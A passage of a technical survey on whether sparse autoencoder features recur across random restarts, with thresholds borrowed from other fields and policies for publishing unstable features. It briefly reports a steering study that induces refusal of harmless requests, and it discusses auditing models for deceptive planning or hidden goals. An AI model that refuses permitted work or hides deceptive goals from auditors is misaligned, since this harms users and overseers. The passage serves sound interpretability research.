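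A different measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained networks, while in the random networks they kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend running random baselines routinely and measuring how abstract features are.

Gerasimov and colleagues applied this control to restarts by using a GPT-2 with random weights. Its share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, while the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. Whether features recurred across restarts therefore distinguished the two networks, although explanations could score highly for both.

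Explanations can be more informative than their scores. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the explanations of features from the trained network, along with 100 labelled examples. It classified 100 other features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

The random-network result covers a single model, and low recurrence there does not prove that the activations have no structure. GPT-2 distinguishes about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 16,384 features of the SAE. If a random network treats most tokens alike, different runs may learn features for different tokens. Recurrence would then collapse because different dictionaries are equally good. Still, the control shows that SAE training alone is not enough to make features recur.

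### Cut-offs from null networks, fixed in advance

Patil and colleagues used null networks to calculate their cut-offs. They measured how closely a feature's activity followed a physical quantity, such as the steepness of a shock wave. For each equation they used to develop the method, they calculated the same statistic on five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations or on variants of the same equation. Each statistic's cut-off was the 95th percentile of its null values.

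A single cut-off for all the equations would have given different results. In the network for the heat equation, the best feature had a correlation of 0.80 with the curvature of the solution, but it did not pass because features in null networks correlated with it just as strongly. In a network for Burgers' equation, which describes how shock waves form, a feature with a correlation of 0.61 with one term of the equation passed because the cut-off was 0.465.

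Patil and colleagues rejected a simpler baseline that shuffles the physical quantity across points in space and time. Shuffling destroys smoothness, and every network of this kind produces smooth functions, so all the quantities they tried passed that test easily. A weakness of their own baseline is that, with 20 null networks, the 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the two highest values.

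An analyst could set the cosine cut-off for restarts in the same way, by training SAEs with different seeds on a random network and recording each feature's highest cosine similarity to a feature in another run. With 16,384 features, a cut-off at the 95th percentile of these similarities would let through about 819 null features, while one at the 99.9th percentile would let through about 16.

Analysts who choose cut-offs after seeing the results can pick ones that favour their conclusion. To prevent this, Patil and colleagues wrote five predictions and their scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped record of it before training networks on three new equations. A linear model predicted a physical quantity from the network's activations, and to pass, the share of variation it explained had to exceed the null cut-off by at least 0.05. All five predictions held, and 23 of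 the 24 individual tests passed, but some other predictions they had fixed in advance failed. These thresholds concerned physical quantities, not agreement between seeds, but a study of restarts could fix its cosine cut-off, recurrence rate and number of runs in the same way.

### Conventions for clusters and Markov chains

Some fields have agreed on working cut-offs. For clusters, Christian Hennig's *clusterboot*, a function for the programming language R, draws 100 bootstrap samples by default and clusters each one. For every original cluster, it finds the most similar new cluster and calculates the Jaccard index of their points. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* suggests how to interpret the average:

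| Mean Jaccard index | Interpretation | Points a cluster of 100 can swap at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable | 8 |
| 0.75 or more | Stable | 14 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | A pattern exists, but its members are doubtful | 25 |
| Below 0.60 | Not to be trusted | – |

A cluster counts as dissolved in a sample if its index is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, each of the two matched clusters has more than half its points in the other, so the match must be unique. The documentation warns that an inflexible method can produce clusters that are stable but not valid. The cut-offs are meant for bootstrap samples, whereas restarts on fixed data leave out sampling error, so a value of 0.75 may be less impressive for restarts.

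Statisticians who use Markov chain sampling, such as Gibbs sampling, run several chains from different starting points and compare them with a statistic called $\hat{R}$. For long chains, it is approximately

$$\hat{R} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{V}{W}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the chains' means and $W$ is the average variance within a chain. If the chains agree, $\hat{R}$ is close to 1. If one chain stays around 5 and another around −5, each with a variance of 1, $\hat{R}$ is about 7.1.

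This formula gives 1 for two chains with the same mean, even if their variances are 1 and 9. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) shows that the traditional $\hat{R}$ misses such failures, as well as some in heavy-tailed distributions, and proposes a rank-based version that detects them. *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) compares chains at different quantiles of the distribution and finds problems that other versions miss.

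$\hat{R}$ compares the variance between chains with the variance within them. An optimizer run that has converged returns a single solution, with no within-run variance, so a restart test needs another scale for judging the differences between restarts, such as a null baseline.

### Conventions for mutational signatures

Cancer researchers have calibrated a stability rule on simulated data with known answers. Processes such as tobacco smoking leave characteristic patterns of DNA changes, called mutational signatures. Researchers find these signatures by applying non-negative matrix factorization to a table of how often each mutation type occurs in each tumour.

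*Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* (Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used tool for this. For each possible number of signatures, the tool runs 100 factorizations by default. Each one uses a new random start and a resampled version of the table, so the results mix the two sources of disagreement. The tool then clusters the signatures from all the runs and gives each cluster a silhouette value from −1 to 1, which is high if the cluster's members resemble each other more than they resemble the members of the nearest other cluster.

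For whole genomes, the tool accepts a solution if the average stability is above 0.80 and no signature is below 0.20. For exomes, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, the limits are 0.70 and 0.10, because exomes contain fewer mutations. For whole genomes, the tool then uses the reconstruction error to choose among the accepted solutions, looking for the smallest one that does not describe the tumours significantly worse than the largest.

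Islam and colleagues tested 14 tools on more than 80,000 simulated genomes and exomes. They counted a signature as correct if its cosine with a true one was above 0.90. The much lower cut-off used for SAEs would not work here, because signatures have no negative entries and so even unrelated ones can have a high cosine. For example, two signatures whose 96 entries are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

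In the hardest simulations without noise, SigProfilerExtractor had an F1 score of about 0.90, while every other tool scored below 0.80. Its results were almost as good when it estimated the number of signatures as when the researchers supplied the right number. This small difference is direct evidence that its selection rule works, at least for data like the simulated tumours.

*Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis* describes a simulation in which the same tool's stability scores were misleading. The table shows results from ten repetitions at each sample size, and the stability scores are medians.

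| Tumours | Repetitions that found every signature | Average stability | Lowest stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The solutions for 500 tumours were almost perfectly stable but always incomplete. Their reconstruction error was more than three times as high as with 10,000 tumours, which may be because they merge several signatures into one. All three rows pass the standard limits. A stricter limit that requires an average above 0.9 would reject the mostly correct solutions and keep the wrong ones.

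Researchers use different stability thresholds with this tool. *FGFR4-associated APOBEC3 mutagenesis characterizes HER2-enriched subtype of human breast cancer* required an average stability of at least 0.80, while *Genomic landscape of adult testicular germ cell tumours* required more than 0.9. Both studies ran 500 factorizations for each number of signatures. *A redefined InDel taxonomy provides insights into mutational signatures* also used 500 with SigProfilerExtractor, but the default 20 with another tool, MuSiCal. Extra factorizations make the stability estimate more precise, but in the simulated case with 500 tumours they would only have confirmed the wrong answer.

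## Whether to withhold features when restarts disagree

In a typical interpretability pipeline, an analyst trains an SAE, has a language model label its features, and passes the labelled features to people who study or steer the original model. If another seed would have produced partly different features, the analyst has to decide whether to publish all the features, withhold some, or discard the whole dictionary.

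### Five policies for one dictionary

The table applies five policies, the second in two versions, to the GPT-2 dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues compared with 95 other runs. Of the dictionary's 16,384 features, about 8,550 were stable, 1,610 were unstable and 6,220 fell in between. The last column estimates how many of the 64 features active on an average token each policy would show the reader. The estimate uses how often the features are active, which implies that an average token activates about 38 stable features, 3 unstable ones and 23 in between.

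| Policy | Features published individually | Active features shown, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold every feature that is not stable | 8,550 | 38 |
| Withhold only the unstable features | 14,770 | 61 |
| Replace the unstable features with their shared subspace | 14,770 | 61 |
| Publish everything with a recurrence rate | 16,384 | 64 |
| Ignore restarts and publish whatever passes a test of effect | Up to 16,384 | Up to 64 |

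Rejecting the dictionary would discard 8,550 features that each had a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs. That is hard to justify here, though rejection would be reasonable for the SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, where most features did not recur.

If two teams with different seeds both published only their stable features, their lists would be nearly the same. But the lists would omit the 6,220 features that are neither stable nor unstable, even though these recur in about 60% of runs on average. A typical token would be missing about 40% of its active features. Withholding only the unstable features would remove far fewer, about 3 of every 64 active features.

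Reporting a subspace is a good idea when the subspace is small. If several features divide up the circle of hues, an analyst can report the circle without committing to one way of dividing it. But the unstable features in GPT-2 spread over about 500 of the 768 dimensions, and a reader would learn little from a report of so large a subspace. The analyst would first have to split the 1,610 features into smaller groups and check that each group recurs across restarts.

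Reporting a recurrence rate, such as "matched in 60 of 95 runs at a cosine of 0.7", keeps every feature and lets readers choose their own cut-off. However, it requires many runs, and people who only look at the labels may ignore it. Testing a feature's effect by amplifying or removing it requires no extra runs. It is unknown how many of the 16,384 features would pass such a test, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed features in large random groups, and a group's average effect is weak evidence about any one feature in it.

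### Arguments for withholding

Song and colleagues want researchers to measure consistency and to favour training methods that improve it. They do not propose withholding features, but their reasons also support withholding those that fail to recur.

One reason to withhold features when restarts disagree is reproducibility. Researchers often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a chain of features that influence one another, and Song and colleagues point out that circuits become hard to replicate if every run yields different features. The problem grows with the length of the chain. If a circuit has ten features and each recurs independently in 75% of runs, all ten will appear in a new run only about 6% of the time. If each recurs in 95% of runs, all ten will appear about 60% of the time.

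Differences between runs also waste labour, because people have to identify and label features again for each new SAE. With an average recurrence rate of 0.75, labels for about 12,300 of the GPT-2 features could carry over to a new run, leaving about 4,100 to write. If only 42% of 32,768 features recur, as Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia, the new run needs about 19,000 new labels. These figures assume that matched features mean the same thing, which an analyst would still have to check.

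Song and colleagues also consider SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders can read the published explanations but cannot retrain the SAE to check them. If outsiders have evidence that a feature emerged in several runs, they can at least be more confident that it is not an accident of one starting point.

Nelson and colleagues set a higher standard. They call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement because people use SAEs for steering, interpretation and oversight, where mistakes can be serious. They add that in scientific uses, unstable features would make a study's statistical power vary from run to run. Their definition covers the codes as well as the dictionary, and ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia shared only about 23 of 40 active features. If applied strictly, the requirement would therefore rule out whole dictionaries, including their most stable features.

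This requirement is too strict as a rule for publication. Data can determine some features and not others, so rejecting the whole dictionary because its codes are not fully determined would also discard the features that the data do determine. The requirement makes more sense as a goal for new training methods, which is how Nelson and colleagues use it.

### Arguments against withholding

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and should not be read as a complete list of the features a model truly uses. In their view, researchers look for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which they can then divide further. A second run that divides the space differently does not refute the first, just as a library can be sorted by either period or subject.

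A supporter of withholding can accept Paulo and Belrose's view and still ask what the division is useful for. If a feature helps to detect toxic text, the analyst can measure how well it does so. But usefulness does not support claims such as "the model represents this concept as one unit", because an equally useful dictionary may lack that unit. Their view is therefore a reason to keep the features, but it weakens many of the claims that people make about them.

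Withholding also loses interpretable features. About 1,000 of the unstable GPT-2 features had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy. A supporter of withholding can reply that many of these features respond only to spelling patterns, and that even features from a random network can have accurate descriptions. But not every unstable feature is trivial. For example, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for US Supreme Court citations in one SAE but not in another.

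Rare features also tend to recur less often across restarts. A safety researcher may be looking for a feature that appears in very little text, such as a response to an unusual kind of dangerous request. A rule for withholding features that don't recur would tend to remove such features first.

The most direct argument against withholding is that a direction can have a real effect without recurring. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes steering with the formula

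$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $h$ is the model's activation, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rest of the model then computes its output from $h'$. No other run appears in this calculation, so the effect of adding $\alpha d$ is the same whether every other SAE contains $d$ or none does.

In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model given an English prompt mixed Chinese into its answer. The researchers found a strongly active feature for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. That repair would have worked even if no other seed had produced the feature.

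Song and colleagues object that steering, unlearning and removing bias all assume that the targeted features are consistent entities. This assumption matters when someone repeats the intervention with a new SAE, since the feature may be missing or have a different number. But an analyst who saves the vector $d$ can repeat the intervention on the same model without retraining anything.

But an effect does not show that the direction is a natural unit. The "blue square" feature, for example, has the direction $d = (b + s)/\sqrt{2}$, where $b$ and $s$ are the perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square". A run with only the two separate features can produce exactly the same change by adding both, so the effect, though real, gives no reason to prefer one dictionary over the other. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional behaviour does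 not guarantee reproducible features. Whether a feature recurs across restarts and whether it has an effect must be tested separately.

On balance, these arguments favour publishing every live feature with what is known about its recurrence, and withholding the claims that its recurrence does not support. Marking a feature as unstable lets readers decide whether to ignore it, whereas they cannot recover a feature that the analyst removed.

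### The cost of extra runs

Measuring recurrence rates is expensive because it requires many training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion tokens 96 times to study one layer of GPT-2. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five sizes of language model, up to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs at three places in each layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in the release's technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, that training even one full set of good SAEs remains costly. It would be unreasonable to expect them to train 96 sets.

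A smaller check is often enough. A second run at a few representative settings gives the average share of features that recur. If a claim depends on one particular feature, the analyst can look for only that feature in a few new runs. If a feature chosen in advance appears in all five of five new runs, its recurrence rate is at least 55%, with 95% confidence.

Six statistics from *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* can guide the decision with less compute, because they need only a single run. They include how often and how strongly a feature is active and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. The best single predictor is crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be more stable because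 a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions.

The table shows how well a classifier trained on an SAE for Pythia-70M works on other models. Each score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one. For comparison, the table also gives the score of a classifier trained on the target model's own labels. All the SAEs had 64 active features and were trained on 500 million tokens.

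| Target model | Classifier from Pythia-70M | Classifier from the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 |

A laboratory could therefore run several seeds on a small model and use the results on larger models from the same family. However, the figures in the table depend on rescaling each statistic to the target model. Without rescaling, the score on GPT-2 fell to 0.414, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on an SAE at 50 million tokens also did poorly on the same SAE at a billion tokens, scoring at most 0.697.

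Even the best of these AUROCs is too low to decide whether to withhold individual features. If the classifier's scores for stable and unstable features follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that keeps 90% of the stable features also keeps about 38% of the unstable ones at the AUROC of 0.869 reached on Pythia-70M itself. At the 0.772 reached on GPT-2, it keeps about 59% of them.

The labels are also coarse. In the main experiment, a feature counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs and as unstable if it had a match in neither. A feature that recurs in 60% of runs would count as stable 36% of the time and as unstable 16% of the time, and the classifier would ignore it the other 48% of the time. The classifier can flag features for a closer look, but it does not measure how often the many features in between recur.

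### Exploration, steering and claims that a feature exists

Researchers exploring a model use features to form hypotheses that they will test in some other way. They may never think of a hypothesis if the feature that would suggest it is withheld, which is worse than running one failed test because a feature was misleading. Exploration therefore requires the least evidence that a feature recurs across restarts, as long as the researchers run the later test on new text and don't treat the feature's label as a finding.

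Using a feature for steering requires evidence of its effect on the model. The analyst should compare the feature with random directions of the same length, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. The analyst should also look for side effects on unrelated tasks. Both checks are necessary even when a direction appears in every run, because it can still affect several behaviours at once, or none.

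A steering experiment in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between steering a model and making a claim about it. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen3 chat models and looked for features that would make a model refuse requests. As candidates, they selected features that were active often and strongly during the assistant's refusal in an example where a user asks how to hack into a computer system. They then steered the models on three sets of prompts, trying to make them refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

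He and colleagues report that the selected features steered the models toward refusal. That result would hold even if the features did not appear in any other run, but it would not show that Qwen3 has a single refusal feature, since another SAE might split refusal into separate features for an apology, a judgement that the request is harmful and a decision to stop.

The statement "the model contains a feature for X" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that some direction in the activations carries information about X. One feature from one run can show this if it reliably picks out X in new text, so a single good feature for the Supreme Court citations is enough, even if other runs don't find it. But the information may come directly from the input, so the analyst needs to compare the result with a random network before concluding that the model learned anything about X.

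The stronger meaning is that the model treats X as one unit. Here restarts matter a great deal, because a dictionary that reconstructs the activations equally well without that unit is evidence against the claim. The analyst should report the recurrence rate and also test the feature's effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists three tests:

- **Necessity:** removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses.
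- **Sufficiency:** activating only this feature should produce the behaviour.
- **Specificity:** the effect should match the concept and not extend to others.

Failing a test of necessity and failing to recur across restarts often have the same cause. If the concept remains after the feature is removed, other features probably express it too, and another run may well have produced those instead.

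### Claims that a model lacks a feature

An analyst can check a claim that a model contains a feature by examining the feature a run found, but a claim that the model lacks a feature depends on the search having been complete. A dictionary that misses features therefore cannot support a guarantee such as "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could check such properties by using SAEs to list every feature in a model.

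In their own results, about 35% of a run's 32,768 features had no counterpart in any of eight other runs. Nine runs together contain about 103,000 features that appear in only one run, plus at least 21,000 that several runs share, so any single run has at most about a quarter of the total. Many of these 124,000 features probably describe the same information in different ways, so one run doesn't miss three quarters of what the model represents. But an analyst who fails to find a particular feature in one dictionary has searched only a small part of what SAEs of that kind can find.

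More runs help with features that turn up fairly often. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a feature, nine runs will all miss it only 4% of the time, but if the chance is 5%, they will all miss it 63% of the time.

Restarts do not help if every run misses the same feature. If SAEs learn the most common features first, as Peng and colleagues propose, an SAE that is too small will miss a rare feature from every starting point. Peng and colleagues also tracked features for broad categories and the narrower categories within them, using word prefixes, geography and biological species. In some cases, SAEs recovered a broad category less well as the dictionary grew, then better again at still larger sizes. An analyst who tried only a middle size could wrongly report that the model had no feature for the category.

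A model can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama spread concepts such as the calendar year over many features, so a search for a single "year" feature might fail even though the model represents years. A search can also miss a feature if its label is too vague to show what it does.

Withholding unstable features makes these problems worse. If the GPT-2 dictionary included only its stable features, any search would miss the other 7,830. A user who found no match could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the feature or the analyst had removed it.

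If the analyst knows which concept to look for, a probe is usually a better test than a search through labels. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that such supervised methods may be more reliable when the target is known. A probe can fail on good examples even when the concept is present, because the model may store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

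This problem is serious for audits. McDougall and colleagues list several open problems that their SAEs might help with, including whether SAEs can verify that a model is not planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals. A feature that drives deception would be useful evidence even if it came from only one seed, but finding no such feature would be weak evidence of honesty. An auditor who finds none should report a limited search, for example "no relevant feature in three seeds at two dictionary sizes", along with the results of probes and behavioural tests.

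### What researchers report now

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) advises researchers to publish stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss and the shares of dead and duplicate features. It also recommends trying several SAE architectures and presenting the features as one valid approximate decomposition. It does not recommend withholding features that fail to recur.

Recent releases follow this advice only in part. Google trained every SAE in the first Gemma Scope from the same seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds, but only for four layers of each language model and one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. Residual-stream SAEs at those layers come in twelve combinations, with four sizes and three levels of sparsity. The SAEs for the chat versions of the models also started from the weights of the SAEs for the original versions, so similar features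 in the two sets are not independent evidence.

McDougall and colleagues evaluated the SAEs by reconstruction, how often features are active, and how well a language model can explain them. They note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of the models, recommends particular dictionary sizes and a medium level of sparsity but gives no guidance on seeds. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* makes similar recommendations for people who want to steer a model or find features linked to a behaviour.

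*Qwen-Scope* lists 14 groups of SAEs, which cover seven language models and differ in dictionary size and number of active features. The researchers also use the features to compare benchmarks, assuming that two tests that activate many of the same features measure similar abilities. The comparison depends on which features are active on each question, and Nelson and colleagues found that runs agree least about this. Repeating the comparison with a second seed would show whether the similarity between benchmarks holds even if the individual features change. For their Qwen3 SAEs, He and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, how well the language model worked with the reconstructed activations, and the results of the refusal experiment. None of these measures would reveal a difference between seeds.

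A medical study comes closer to what the survey recommends. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applied SAEs to a 14.5-million-parameter model of patient records and found that 21% of features recurred across three seeds at a cosine of 0.7. The researchers report this figure and warn against treating individual features as "robust biomarkers". Their main findings, including an advantage in predicting deaths, seemed to hold in the runs they examined, although the features responsible changed from seed to seed. They did not measure how much the predictions varied between seeds, which a hospital would need to know before relying on them.
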